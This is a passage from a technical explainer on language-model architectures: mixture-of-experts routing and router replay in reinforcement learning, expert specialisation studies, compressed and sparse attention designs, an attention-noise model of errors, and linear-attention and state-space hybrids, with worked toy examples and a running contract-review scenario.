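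The researchers used SGLang to run Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,048 maths problems, which produced about 20 million tokens. They then ran the same text through Megatron, a training program, with the same model weights. About 10% of the routing decisions differed. For 94% of tokens, at least one layer chose different experts, and on average about six layers per token did.

For the effect on probabilities, let $r$ be a token's probability in the training program divided by its probability in the serving program. The researchers averaged

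$$r - 1 - \ln r$$

over all tokens. This is an estimate of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. A token contributes 0 if the programs agree and 0.31 if one probability is twice the other ($r = 2$). The average was 0.00154 for the MoE model and 0.00064 for the dense Qwen3-8B. Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the MoE model.

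These two models differ in size as well as design, so the comparison alone wouldn't show that routing is responsible. The remedy is better evidence. Rollout routing replay, or R3, records which experts the serving program used for each token and makes the training program use the same ones. It keeps the training program's own scores for the weights. If $S$ is the recorded set of experts and $s_i$ the training program's score for expert $i$, the weight is

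$$g_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j\in S}\exp(s_j)}$$

for experts in $S$ and zero for all others. With replay, the average for the MoE model fell to 0.00075, close to the dense model's. Most of the extra disagreement therefore came from the choice of experts.

The effect on training was large. The table compares runs with and without replay that used GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. "Collapse" gives the training step at which the run without replay broke down; none of the runs with replay broke down.

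| Starting model and task | Best score without replay | Collapse | Best score with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned on instructions, maths | 62.2 | step 60 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B base model, maths | 61.7 | step 105 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, software engineering | 31.8 | step 90 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fine-tuned for reasoning, maths | 23.6 | step 100 | 26.4 |

In the run that collapsed at step 60, the probabilities of more than 10% of tokens came to differ by more than a factor of two between the programs. With replay, that share stayed below 0.01% and the running time increased by 3.45%.

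Each maths score is the run's best result on the test problems at any checkpoint, which slightly inflates the scores for every method. An existing correction, which reweights tokens by the ratio of their two probabilities, also helped. It prevented the base model from collapsing and brought it to 69.2, 1.5 points behind replay. On the fine-tuned model, it only delayed the collapse until step 105.

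An earlier 2025 method also replayed routes, but took them from the training program's first pass over the answers. It handled routes that shift as the weights change, but couldn't correct a disagreement between the two programs. Developers have since adopted the newer form. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls router replay the most important MoE-specific change for stable reinforcement learning. ZAYA1-8B uses a single expert per token, so a changed route replaces the layer's whole output. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of a post-training system, includes replay as a standard option and notes that it does nothing for a dense model.

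Rounding differences can also disrupt the training of dense models. Thinking Machines Lab trained a dense model of 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, and its scores collapsed partway through when the company didn't correct for the mismatch between its serving and training programs. Training went smoothly once the two programs gave bit-for-bit identical results. Routing seems to make this existing problem considerably worse.

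### What experts specialise in

The effect of swapping one expert for another depends on how much the experts differ, which researchers have disagreed about for years. *OpenMoE* found that routing depends mostly on token identity, that context often plays little part, and that the pattern is set early in training. Other researchers have found experts that are chosen more often for particular subjects.

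Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, labelled all the experts in selected layers of three MoE models. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it added most to the residual stream and had a language model describe its role in one sentence. A second model used that description to distinguish 10 new passages in which the expert was active from 10 in which it wasn't. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

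Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform specific tasks and seldom cover a broad subject or a fixed set of tokens. In OLMoE, a small open MoE model, one expert in an early layer responds to endings of chemical names such as "-amine", and one in a late layer closes brackets in LaTeX. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B handles Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

They also tested whether the descriptions predict what experts do. For 30 random OLMoE experts, a language model wrote sentences that should activate each one and lead it to promote a particular word. In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to that word. This shows only that the router chose the expert, since OLMoE uses 8 of 64 experts per token, but chance alone would produce that result only 12.5% of the time. Experts stayed unused on 80% of the control sentences, which were written for other experts,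 but an expert chosen at random would stay unused on 87.5%.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found that experts were less neatly specialised. The study used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal vectors into many separate features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable concept. For every expert, it took the 20 features that best predicted the expert's selection and sorted them by meaning into about 50 clusters. If each expert had one subject, its 20 features would fall into one cluster. They fell into 11.3 on average in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Random assignment would give about 16.6, so an expert's features are somewhat related but cover many unrelated topics.

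The two results may be compatible. Herbst and colleagues based their description of each expert on the passages where its output was largest, so their labels may capture its most conspicuous function and omit much of what it usually does.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied single neurons inside the experts (the entries of the vector in the middle of a feed-forward block). They gave six MoE models nine groups of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, and split each group in half. For each half, they picked the 6.25% of neurons in every layer that contributed most. Two halves of the same group shared 58–74% of these neurons, while different groups shared 15–24%.

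Some neurons specialise by subject, but experts aren't each dedicated to a single subject. For a typical subject, 13–23% of the experts held 66–83% of the neurons used only for that subject, and the same experts were also used for other subjects. The difference between subjects largely persisted on tokens that occur in all of them, so token identity alone can't explain it.

Routing also varies with the language of the input. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran translations of the same sentences through four MoE models. At each layer, they averaged the routing weights over a sentence's tokens and measured how far the result was from that of the English version. Routing differed most in the first and last layers and least in the middle. The better a model understood a language, the less its middle-layer routing differed from English, with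 correlations between −0.95 and −0.80 in OLMoE and between −0.60 and −0.40 in gpt-oss-20b. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern across layers with English, Chinese and Arabic.

Dense models also process different languages in a shared way in their middle layers, as Bandarkar and colleagues point out, so routing seems to follow an organisation that models develop without it. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues this more generally. The router's score is a dot product, so if two tokens have vectors $x$ and $x'$, their scores for expert $i$ before any rescaling differ by

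$$|(x - x')\cdot e_i| \le |x - x'|\,|e_i|$$

Tokens with similar vectors get similar routing scores, so they mostly go to the same experts. On this view, experts look specialised because the model has already placed related tokens close together. This convincingly explains where specialisation comes from, but the experts' weights may still come to differ once each has received different tokens.

Some studies also find that a few experts account for much of a model's safety behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests.

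### Different errors or less repeatable ones

If the law firm's first model is an MoE model, the firm might run it twice and compare the summaries. Suppose the model always gets the payment term wrong in 8 of the 100 contracts and gets it wrong half the time in 4 others, depending on rounding. Each run then has 10 errors on average. An average of 9 contracts are wrong in both runs, made up of the 8 constant errors and one of the 4 variable ones. The second run therefore exposes only about one in ten of the first run's errors. This variation provides little evidence about whether a dense model would fail on the 8.

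Variations in wording do not always produce errors. Both continuations in the Feynman test are true, since Queens is part of New York City.

Grover (2026), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, compared MoE and dense models on 240 arithmetic problems at several temperatures. Mixtral, an MoE model trained to follow instructions, answered about 30% correctly at every temperature, and the dense Qwen2.5-3B stayed near 12%. The base version of OLMoE, which had no instruction training, fell from 5.8% at temperature 0 to 3.8% at temperature 1. Grover concludes that instruction training matters more than architecture for keeping accuracy stable across temperatures.

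That is plausible, but the three models differ in size, training data and numerical precision, and each ran only once at temperature zero. Grover also reports overall accuracy without comparing the models question by question. This can hide changes, because two runs that each solve 73 of the 240 problems may solve different ones.

Bandarkar and colleagues provide better evidence that routing can affect correctness. They raised the routing scores of middle-layer experts that the models often use for a task in English, and accuracy in other languages rose, typically by 1–2%. One model's accuracy on Bengali maths problems rose from 77.6% to 82.4%. The weights were unchanged, so some of the errors had depended on the choice of experts. But the improvement came from making the routing more like the routing for English, and dense models also do better in languages whose middle-layer representations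 resemble English ones. A dense model may therefore have made the same errors.

A direct test would train a dense and an MoE model on the same data, ask both the same questions many times, and check whether answers differ more between the models than across repeated runs of each one. None of these studies does that, and a regression over existing models can only show whether MoE design is associated with lower error agreement. The studies do provide evidence that routing makes an MoE model less repeatable, and that a server that drops tokens can add errors late in long texts. They give little reason to expect a dropless MoE model to fail on different questions from a dense model with the same training.

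## Attention that stores or reads less: grouped-query, latent, sliding-window and sparse attention

Attention layers determine how much of the earlier text a model can use. When the law firm's model reaches the end of the contract, page 3 affects the output only through the keys and values stored for it, and only if the model still reads them. Developers have reduced how much models store and read, because full attention takes a lot of memory and compute on long texts.

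### What full attention stores

In full multi-head attention, every head has its own keys and values. If a layer has $n_h$ heads of dimension $d_h$, each token adds one key and one value per head to the KV cache, so the layer stores

$$2\,n_h\,d_h$$

numbers per token. For the whole model, multiply by the number of layers and by the bytes per number.

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads of dimension 128. With full attention, each layer would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token. At two bytes each, that is 4.0 MB per token across all layers. If the 80-page contract is 50,000 tokens long, its cache would be 200 GB, and a server needs a separate cache for every conversation.

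### Grouped-query attention

The simplest way to store less is to let several heads share keys and values. *TransMLA* (2025) describes a range of options from full attention, through grouped-query attention (GQA), where each group of heads shares one set, to multi-query attention, where all heads share a single set. With $g$ groups, a layer stores $2\,g\,d_h$ numbers per token. In an example from Raschka, a layer has four heads in two groups, so heads 1 and 2 share one set of keys and values, and heads 3 and 4 share another. Each head keeps its own queries, so heads 1 and 2 can still weight the same tokens differently. With eight groups, a layer of DeepSeek-V3's dimensions would store 2,048 numbers per token, a sixteenth of what full attention needs.

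Test results conflict on whether GQA lowers quality. According to Raschka, GQA performed about as well as full attention in tests from the original GQA paper and Meta's Llama 2 report. He also describes DeepSeek's tests for its earlier V2 model, in which GQA did worse than full attention and DeepSeek's own design did slightly better than both. Raschka would have liked to see the cache sizes of GQA and DeepSeek's design compared as well.

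### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek's design is multi-head latent attention (MLA). It keeps separate keys and values for every head but doesn't store them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the steps. A learned matrix first compresses the token's vector $h$, which has 7,168 entries, into a latent vector $c$ with 512 entries:

$$c = W^{D} h$$

The cache stores $c$. When a later token needs the keys and values, two more learned matrices per head expand it again:

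$$k_i = W^{K}_i c, \qquad v_i = W^{V}_i c$$

Attention then proceeds as usual. In the toy model with "the dog barked", suppose the latent vector is a single number, the first entry of the normalised vector minus the second. "The" gets 0, "dog" 1.2 and "barked" −1.2. If the key matrix multiplies this number by (0.5, −0.5), the key of "dog" is (0.6, −0.6), and its dot product with the query (1.4, 0.2) is 0.72. The attention weights are 51% for "dog", 31% for "the" and 18% for "barked", close to the 47%, 36% and 17% of full attention. The cache holds one number per token instead of four. But a token with the vector (−1, −1) would also get 0, so attention would treat it and "the" identically. The model has to learn a compression that keeps most of the information useful for predicting text.

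Expanding 50,000 latent vectors again for every new token would be slow, but the model can avoid it, because

$$q\cdot(W^{K}c) = \big((W^{K})^{\top}q\big)\cdot c$$

The model converts the query once and compares it directly with the stored latent vectors. In the toy model the converted query is 0.6, and 0.6 × 1.2 again gives 0.72. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the speed limits of text generation, notes that the value matrix can similarly be merged into the layer's output matrix.

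Rotary positions would spoil this shortcut. They turn each key by an angle that depends on its place in the text, so the model would need a different converted query for every stored token. DeepSeek therefore keeps position apart. A separate matrix produces a 64-number key $k^R$, which the model rotates, stores and shares among all heads. Each head adds the two dot products to score an earlier token $j$:

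$$\frac{q^{C}\cdot k^{C}_j + q^{R}\cdot k^{R}_j}{\sqrt{128+64}}$$

$C$ marks the content part and $R$ the rotated part. The cache therefore holds 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token per layer. The table applies each method to DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, at two bytes per number.

| Method | Numbers per token and layer | Whole model, per token | 50,000-token contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 32,768 | 4.0 MB | 200 GB |
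| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 2,048 | 250 KB | 12.5 GB |
| Latent (as in V3) | 576 | 70 KB | 3.5 GB |
| Multi-query | 256 | 31 KB | 1.6 GB |

MLA stores about 57 times less than full attention, but this comparison overstates the practical saving. V3's heads have 16,384 dimensions in total, more than twice the model's width, and a developer who had to store all the keys and values would probably choose smaller heads. MLA stores 3.6 times less than GQA with eight groups, which many developers would use instead.

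Developers at z.AI also found that MLA's quality depends on the training method. In *GLM-5* (2026), MLA scored below eight-group GQA on all four of their tests when they trained with Muon, a newer optimiser than the one DeepSeek used for V3. On the HumanEval coding test, MLA scored 33.5 and GQA scored 38.5. Muon processes each weight matrix as a unit, and MLA's expansion matrices contain the weights of all heads. When the developers split these matrices by head, MLA's HumanEval score rose to 36.7. They describe this as matching GQA, but MLA still trailed on three of the four tests by 1.5 to 2.6 points.

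MLA also needs more arithmetic than GQA during text generation, because each head compares 576 numbers per stored token instead of GQA's 128. The z.AI team reduced the arithmetic by using a third fewer heads and making each one larger.

### Sliding windows

GQA and MLA store less per token but still keep an entry for every token. Sliding-window attention, also called local attention, reads only the most recent $w$ tokens, so a layer's cache stops growing once the text is longer than the window.

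Most models that use windows mix local layers, which have a window, with global layers, which read everything. According to Raschka, Google's Gemma 2 alternates the two types and uses a window of 4,096 tokens, while Gemma 3 has five local layers for every global one and a window of 1,024. On the 50,000-token contract, six ordinary layers would hold 300,000 cache entries. Six Gemma 3 layers would hold 50,000 in the global layer and 5 × 1,024 in the local ones, or 55,120, about 5.4 times fewer.

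Information from beyond the window can still reach a token through stacked layers. In one local layer, a token reads the $w-1$ tokens before it, and each of those has already read the $w-1$ tokens before it in the layer below. Information can therefore travel up to $L(w-1)$ tokens through $L$ local layers. *DeepSeek-V4* uses nearly the same arithmetic to work out how many tokens a server must recompute when part of the cache is missing. V4 also has a small window in every layer, and a server that has stored only the rest of the cache can rebuild the window entries by recomputing the last $w \times L$ tokens. For the larger V4 model, with a window of 128 and 61 layers, that is 7,808 tokens.

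This relay works poorly over long distances. About 48,000 tokens separate page 3 of the contract from the end of page 80, so with Gemma 3's window the payment term would need 47 local layers in a row to get there. At each step, the model would have to copy the term into the vector of a token in between, before any text made the term relevant. Gemma 3's global layers avoid the relay because each can attend to page 3 directly.

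According to Raschka, Google's tests for Gemma 3 found that sliding windows barely affected quality. z.AI saw a much larger loss when it replaced full attention with a 4,096-token window in every second layer of GLM-9B, a 40-layer model. On RULER, a set of tests that require finding and combining items in long texts, the model's score at 128,000 tokens fell from 75.3 to 6.5 without further training. After further training on 190 billion tokens, it reached 44.9.

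The choice of layers mattered a great deal. When the developers searched for the layers that could best do without full attention, and again gave windows to half the model's layers, the model scored 54.0 before further training and 69.6 after it. On RepoQA, a test of finding functions in code, even this version lost 14.7 points at 128,000 tokens. Gemma 3 trained with windows throughout, while GLM-9B adapted to them late, which may explain part of the gap between the two companies' results. z.AI also chose tests that are sensitive to distant information.

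Mistral used sliding-window attention in earlier models but switched it off in Mistral Small 3.1. Raschka guesses that this was because speed was the priority for that model, and sliding windows save memory but don't necessarily make replies faster.

### Learned sparse attention

A window keeps the latest tokens whatever they contain. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, or DSA, selects tokens by content instead. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small extra network called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token $s$ for the current token $t$:

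$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s)$$

The sum runs over the indexer's heads. The queries $q_{t,j}$ and weights $w_{t,j}$ come from the current token, the short indexer key $k_s$ comes from the earlier token, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which are about 4% of the text at the end of the contract, and runs ordinary MLA on only those.

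Suppose the toy model keeps two tokens and the indexer ranks "dog" first, "the" second and "barked" third. "Dog" then gets 57% of the attention, "the" gets 43%, and "barked" gets none, because the cut-off is abrupt, as it is in expert routing. The update for "barked" is (1.23, 0.54) instead of (1.05, 0.69).

DeepSeek added DSA to a finished model in two stages. For the first 1,000 steps, it froze the model and trained only the indexer to reproduce the attention weights, summed over all heads. It then trained the whole model with sparse attention on 944 billion tokens. DSA reduces arithmetic but not memory, because the cache still holds every latent vector, plus the indexer's keys.

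The indexer must also scan the entire text for every new token. In GLM-5.1, which uses DSA, the indexer has 32 heads that each compare 128 numbers, according to *SparDA* (2026). The attention module has 64 heads, and if each compares 576 numbers, as in MLA generally, the indexer needs one-ninth as much computation per stored token. But attention reads only 2,048 tokens, so by this rough count the indexer needs more computation than attention once the text passes about 18,000 tokens. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) makes the same point in general terms and identifies the indexer as the main bottleneck for long inputs.

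In GLM-5.2, z.AI reduced this cost by reusing selections. *LongStraw* (2026), a paper on training with very long texts, reports that 21 of the model's 78 layers compute a selection and the other 57 reuse one from a nearby layer. This saves most of the scanning, but if one indexer misses the amendment on page 78, the layers that reuse its selection will miss it too.

The developers' tests suggest that DSA has little effect on quality on average. DeepSeek compared V3.2-Exp, the first model with DSA, with its predecessor V3.1-Terminus and found similar scores on its benchmarks and nearly equal ratings from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, the DSA model scored four points higher.

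z.AI adapted GLM-5 to DSA with much less training, 20 billion tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the base model with DSA did better than the MLA version on SQuAD (86.0 against 79.7), which tests answering questions from a passage, and worse on HotpotQA (63.0 against 66.3), which requires combining facts from several passages. A layer that ignores all but 2,048 tokens can lose information, although z.AI calls DSA "lossless by construction". In one of z.AI's own experiments, training only the indexer of a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, lowered its RULER score at 128,000 tokens from 79.2 to 71.4. The gap narrowed to 0.35 points only after z.AI trained the whole model on 150 billion tokens.

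V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp are an unusually close pair. Raschka's *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* uses DeepSeek V3 and V3.2 as an example of models that look alike apart from their attention. But DeepSeek reports only overall scores for V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp, so we can't tell from them whether the two models fail on the same questions. DeepSeek also built the newer model from the older one's weights, so much of any overlap in their errors could be inherited.

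### Compressing several tokens into one entry

DeepSeek-V4 also stores fewer cache entries than there are tokens, using two types of attention layer. Compressed sparse attention merges every 4 tokens into one entry, which is a learned weighted average of those tokens and the 4 before them. An indexer then selects up to 512 entries in V4-Flash, the smaller model, or 1,024 in V4-Pro. Heavily compressed attention merges 128 tokens into each entry and reads all the entries. Both types also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, partly because a token can't read the unfinished block it belongs to.

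For the contract, a compressed sparse layer in V4-Flash holds 12,500 entries and reads about 4% of them. A heavily compressed layer holds 391, each covering about a fifth of a page. The new payment term on page 78 would share one of these entries with several neighbouring sentences, so the model probably depends on the less compressed layers to retrieve the exact number.

DeepSeek reports that V4's cache is about 2% of the size of eight-group GQA's with a million tokens of text, and the published settings support this figure. Each cache entry is a vector of 512 numbers that serves as both key and value. A compressed sparse layer stores one entry for every four tokens, or 128 numbers per token, plus 32 for the indexer. A heavily compressed layer stores 4 numbers per token. The average of 82 is 4% of GQA's 2,048, and V4 stores most of these numbers in one byte instead of two, which brings the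 total to about 2%. The effect on quality is harder to isolate because DeepSeek changed the residual connections and the optimiser in the same models.

### Who uses which design

The table lists open models with documented attention designs. The details for OLMo 2, Llama 4, Mistral and Gemma come from Raschka, and the split of V4-Flash's layers comes from *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026).

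| Model | Attention design |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (2025) | Full multi-head attention; grouped-query in the later 32B version |
| Llama 4 (2025) | Grouped-query |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (2025) | Grouped-query, no window |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | Grouped-query; five layers with a 1,024-token window per global layer |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024), Mistral 3 Large (2025) | Latent |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 (2026) | Latent, with DSA |
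| GLM-5.2 (2026) | Latent, with DSA; 21 layers select tokens and 57 reuse their selections |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 2 layers with a 128-token window, 21 compressed sparse, 20 heavily compressed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 2 heavily compressed layers, then both compressed types in alternation |

Models from different companies can have nearly the same attention design. GLM-5 adopted both MLA and DSA from DeepSeek, so a firm that pairs it with DeepSeek-V3.2 gets two separately trained models that process long contracts in much the same way. Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-V4 would differ far more.

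### Attention noise on long, repetitive tasks

Different attention designs might still share a weakness. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that errors on long, repetitive tasks come from small inaccuracies in attention that add up over the text. They tested this by sending about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, covering eight tasks that included reversing lists, adding and multiplying long numbers, and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

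Their argument compares the real model with an ideal one that never errs. At each step of an addition, a model needs only two digits and a carry, so the ideal model ignores the rest. The real model's query and key matrices are slightly off, which gives irrelevant digits a little weight, and the output vector drifts from the ideal one. Because the text consists of the same few symbols repeated, these small errors tend to point the same way, and the typical drift grows in proportion to the length $c$. The researchers assume that the drift has $q$ independent components, each normally distributed, and that the model picks a wrong token when the drift exceeds a fixed threshold. The probability of a fully correct answer is then

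$$a(c) = \frac{\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\,\frac{q}{2rc^{2}}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, $\gamma$ is its incomplete version, and $r$ measures the noise per token. With $q = 2$, this simplifies to

$$a(c) = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

If $r$ is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. If slips instead occurred independently at every token, at a rate that also gave 63% at length 100, accuracy would decline more gradually, from 80% at length 50 to 40% at length 200.

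With $r$ and $q$ fitted separately for each model and task, the formula matched almost all the results. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, but it fitted when the prompt prescribed one method. In the Tower of Hanoi task, accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, even though the prompt supplied the algorithm. Raju and Netrapalli take this as evidence against an earlier claim that such collapses show a failure of reasoning. In a multiplication test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to label each digit's place, did better than the stronger Pro model without labels.

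The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than for the curve. Raju and Netrapalli inferred attention noise from accuracy scores rather than measuring it inside the models. A version in which the errors aren't aligned, so drift grows only with the square root of the length, fits equally well on average. They prefer the version with aligned errors because its values of $q$ are small enough to interpret as the number of plausible wrong tokens.

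The study also doesn't compare attention designs. DeepSeek R1 has V3's latent attention, and Google has not published the design of Gemini 2.5. On a task that chains simple multiplications and additions, the fitted noise $r$ was almost nine times higher for R1 than for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the models also differ in size, data and training, and $r$ depends on the prompt. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that designs such as DSA might reduce the noise by removing irrelevant tokens. If they are right, a model that reads only 2,048 tokens should stop accumulating noise beyond that length. Running V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp on the same long tasks would be a reasonable test.

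The formula gives the share of wrong answers at each length but doesn't identify which inputs fail, so two models with the same $r$ and $q$ could err on different problems. Even so, sharing this weakness would make their errors overlap. Suppose both models follow the curve above, half the problems have length 50 and half have length 200, and the models' errors are independent among problems of the same length. Each model is wrong on 40% of all problems. Both are wrong on 30%, compared with 16% if their errors were independent overall, because both fail mostly on the long problems.

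## Linear attention, state-space layers and hybrid models

A sliding window keeps a layer's memory small by discarding old tokens. Linear attention and state-space layers also use a fixed amount of memory, but they add every token to a running summary. Page 3 of a contract therefore still affects the summary at page 80, mixed with everything in between. The summary can't keep every detail because its size is fixed, which is a predictable weakness of these layers. A hybrid model uses them for most of its depth and full attention in the rest. This is probably the largest departure from the standard transformer among frontier models that generate text from left to right.

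### From softmax to a running summary

In full attention, the weight of an earlier token $i$ for the current token $t$ depends on $\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})$. The model can compute this number only once it has the query, so it must keep every key and value until then. Linear attention replaces the exponential with the product $\phi(q_t)\cdot\phi(k_i)$, where the feature map $\phi$ is a function that transforms each vector separately. The output becomes

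$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{i\le t}\big(\phi(q_t)\cdot\phi(k_i)\big)\,v_i}{\sum_{i\le t}\phi(q_t)\cdot\phi(k_i)}$$

The query is now the same factor in every term, so we can move it outside the sums. With vectors written as rows, this gives

$$o_t = \frac{\phi(q_t)\,S_t}{\phi(q_t)\cdot z_t},\qquad S_t = \sum_{i\le t}\phi(k_i)^{\top}v_i,\qquad z_t=\sum_{i\le t}\phi(k_i)$$

The two sums don't involve the query, so the model can add each token as it arrives and then discard its key and value:

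$$S_t = S_{t-1}+\phi(k_t)^{\top}v_t,\qquad z_t = z_{t-1}+\phi(k_t)$$

For a head of dimension $d$, $S_t$ has $d^2$ entries and $z_t$ has $d$, however long the text is. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this fixed size to treat linear attention as a recurrent network, the kind of model that attention replaced in 2017.

Take "the dog barked" again, with the keys, values and query from the first example and a feature map that leaves vectors unchanged. After three tokens the state is

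$$S = \begin{pmatrix}3.00 & 1.56\\ 1.56 & 3.00\end{pmatrix},\qquad z = (2.6,\ 2.6)$$

The query (1.4, 0.2) reads out (4.51, 2.78), and dividing by 4.16 gives (1.08, 0.67). Full attention gave (1.05, 0.69). "Dog" gets 48% of the weight, compared with 47% before.

The two methods differ more when a query should pick out a single token. If the query were ten times as long, (14, 2), softmax would put 94% of the weight on "dog", while linear attention would still put 48% there because the factor of ten cancels in the division. Other feature maps can sharpen the weights, but this simple version can only take a broad average.

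Kimi K3's linear layers save memory on long inputs by keeping one 128 × 128 matrix per head instead of a cache that grows with every token, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. With 96 heads, each layer stores about 1.6 million numbers. A latent-attention layer that stores 576 numbers per token, as DeepSeek-V3's do, would reach that total after about 2,700 tokens and 18 times that total by the end of the 50,000-token contract.

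### State-space layers and Mamba's gates

The plain recurrence never removes anything from the state, but newer layers let old content fade. In *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write this broad family as $S_t = A_tS_{t-1}+k_t^{\top}v_t$, usually without the division by $z_t$. The matrix $A_t$ determines how much of the old state is kept at each step.

State-space models reached almost the same form from signal processing. Mamba, the best-known of them, updates a state $h$ for each incoming token vector $x_t$ and reads an output $y_t$ from it:

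$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\,x_t,\qquad y_t = C_t^{\top}h_t$$

$A$ sets the basic rate of decay, $B_t$ controls what the layer writes to its state, and $C_t$ controls what it reads from the state. The gate $\Delta_t$ is a positive number that controls both how much the layer forgets and how much it writes. Suppose $A=-1$, $B_t=1$, the state is 2 and the new input is 1. With $\Delta_t=0.1$, the layer keeps 90% of the old state and adds 0.1, which gives 1.91. With $\Delta_t=3$, it keeps 5% and adds 3, which gives 3.10.

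Older state-space models used the same $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ for every token. Mamba computes all three from the current token's vector, so it can in principle store important tokens strongly and mostly ignore filler. This matters over long distances because the losses at each token multiply. With $A=-1$, a layer would keep at least half of what it stored on page 3 through the 48,000 tokens to the end of the contract only if $\Delta$ averaged less than about 0.000014 over those tokens.

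Before the state update, a Mamba block also applies a short convolution that blends each token with the few preceding it. These additions seem to help. When *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) replaced only the attention block of a Llama 2 design, Mamba-2 came much closer to softmax attention than plain linear attention did.

### The gated delta rule

Fading removes old content indiscriminately, whereas a contract often requires a specific replacement. The delta rule looks up what the state currently holds for a key and writes only the difference from the new value. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) writes the state as a matrix $W$ that turns a key into a value. Gated DeltaNet, which combines the delta rule with a forgetting gate like Mamba's, then works as follows:

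$$\bar v_t = \alpha_t W_{t-1}k_t,\qquad W_t = \alpha_t W_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-\bar v_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The layer computes both gates from the token. The forgetting gate $\alpha_t$ is the share of the old state that the layer keeps, and $\beta_t$ is the strength of the correction.

Suppose a toy state stores two facts as single numbers. The key (1, 0) stands for the payment term, 30 days, and (0, 1) for the notice period, 12 months, so $W=(30, 12)$. The amendment on page 78 then has the key (1, 0) and the value 45. Plain linear attention would add 45 to get (75, 12), and after the division the payment term would read as 37.5. With $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=1$, Gated DeltaNet first scales the state to (27, 10.8). It then adds 18, the difference between 45 and the stored 27, which gives (45, 10.8). The payment term is now right, but the notice period has dropped from 12 months to 10.8.

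Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a variant from Moonshot, gives every key dimension its own forgetting gate. With gates of 0.9 and 1, the result would be (45, 12), and the notice period would be preserved. A single number $\beta$ still controls both erasing and writing in KDA, whereas *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates the two. The average score on a set of common-sense tests rose from 52.1 to 53.1 for purely recurrent models, and from 52.3 to 54.0 for those that also had sliding-window attention.

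### Which models are hybrids

AI21 Labs released Jamba, an early large hybrid, in 2024. Jamba has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers and replaces every second feed-forward block with an MoE layer. Mamba saves memory on long texts and MoE saves arithmetic per token, so the two combine well. In *MoE-Mamba* (Pióro, Ciebiera and colleagues, 2024), small models that combined the two without attention reached the same training error as plain Mamba in 2.35 times fewer steps.

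Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every full-attention layer. The full attention is also gated, so the model multiplies its output by a learned factor. Qwen3.5 kept the pattern. According to the *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a speech model built on the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, that model has 30 Gated DeltaNet layers and 10 full-attention layers, all with MoE feed-forward blocks. The speech model's developers wanted the full-attention layers for exact retrieval of details such as the sound of a reference voice or a line far back in a script.

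Moonshot's *Kimi Linear*, from October 2025, uses the same three-to-one ratio with KDA, so three quarters of its layers need no per-token cache. Moonshot reports that it matched or beat full-attention models of the same size on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. Moonshot then used the design at full scale in K3, which has 104 billion active parameters and 93 layers, 69 with KDA and 24 with gated latent attention (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). The gated latent attention layers are every fourth layer and the last, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. In K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, those 24 layers use DeepSeek's sparse attention instead, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

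| Model | Fixed-state layers | Layers with attention over the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Jamba (2024) | Mamba | 1 in 8 |
| Qwen3-Next (2025) | Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4, gated |
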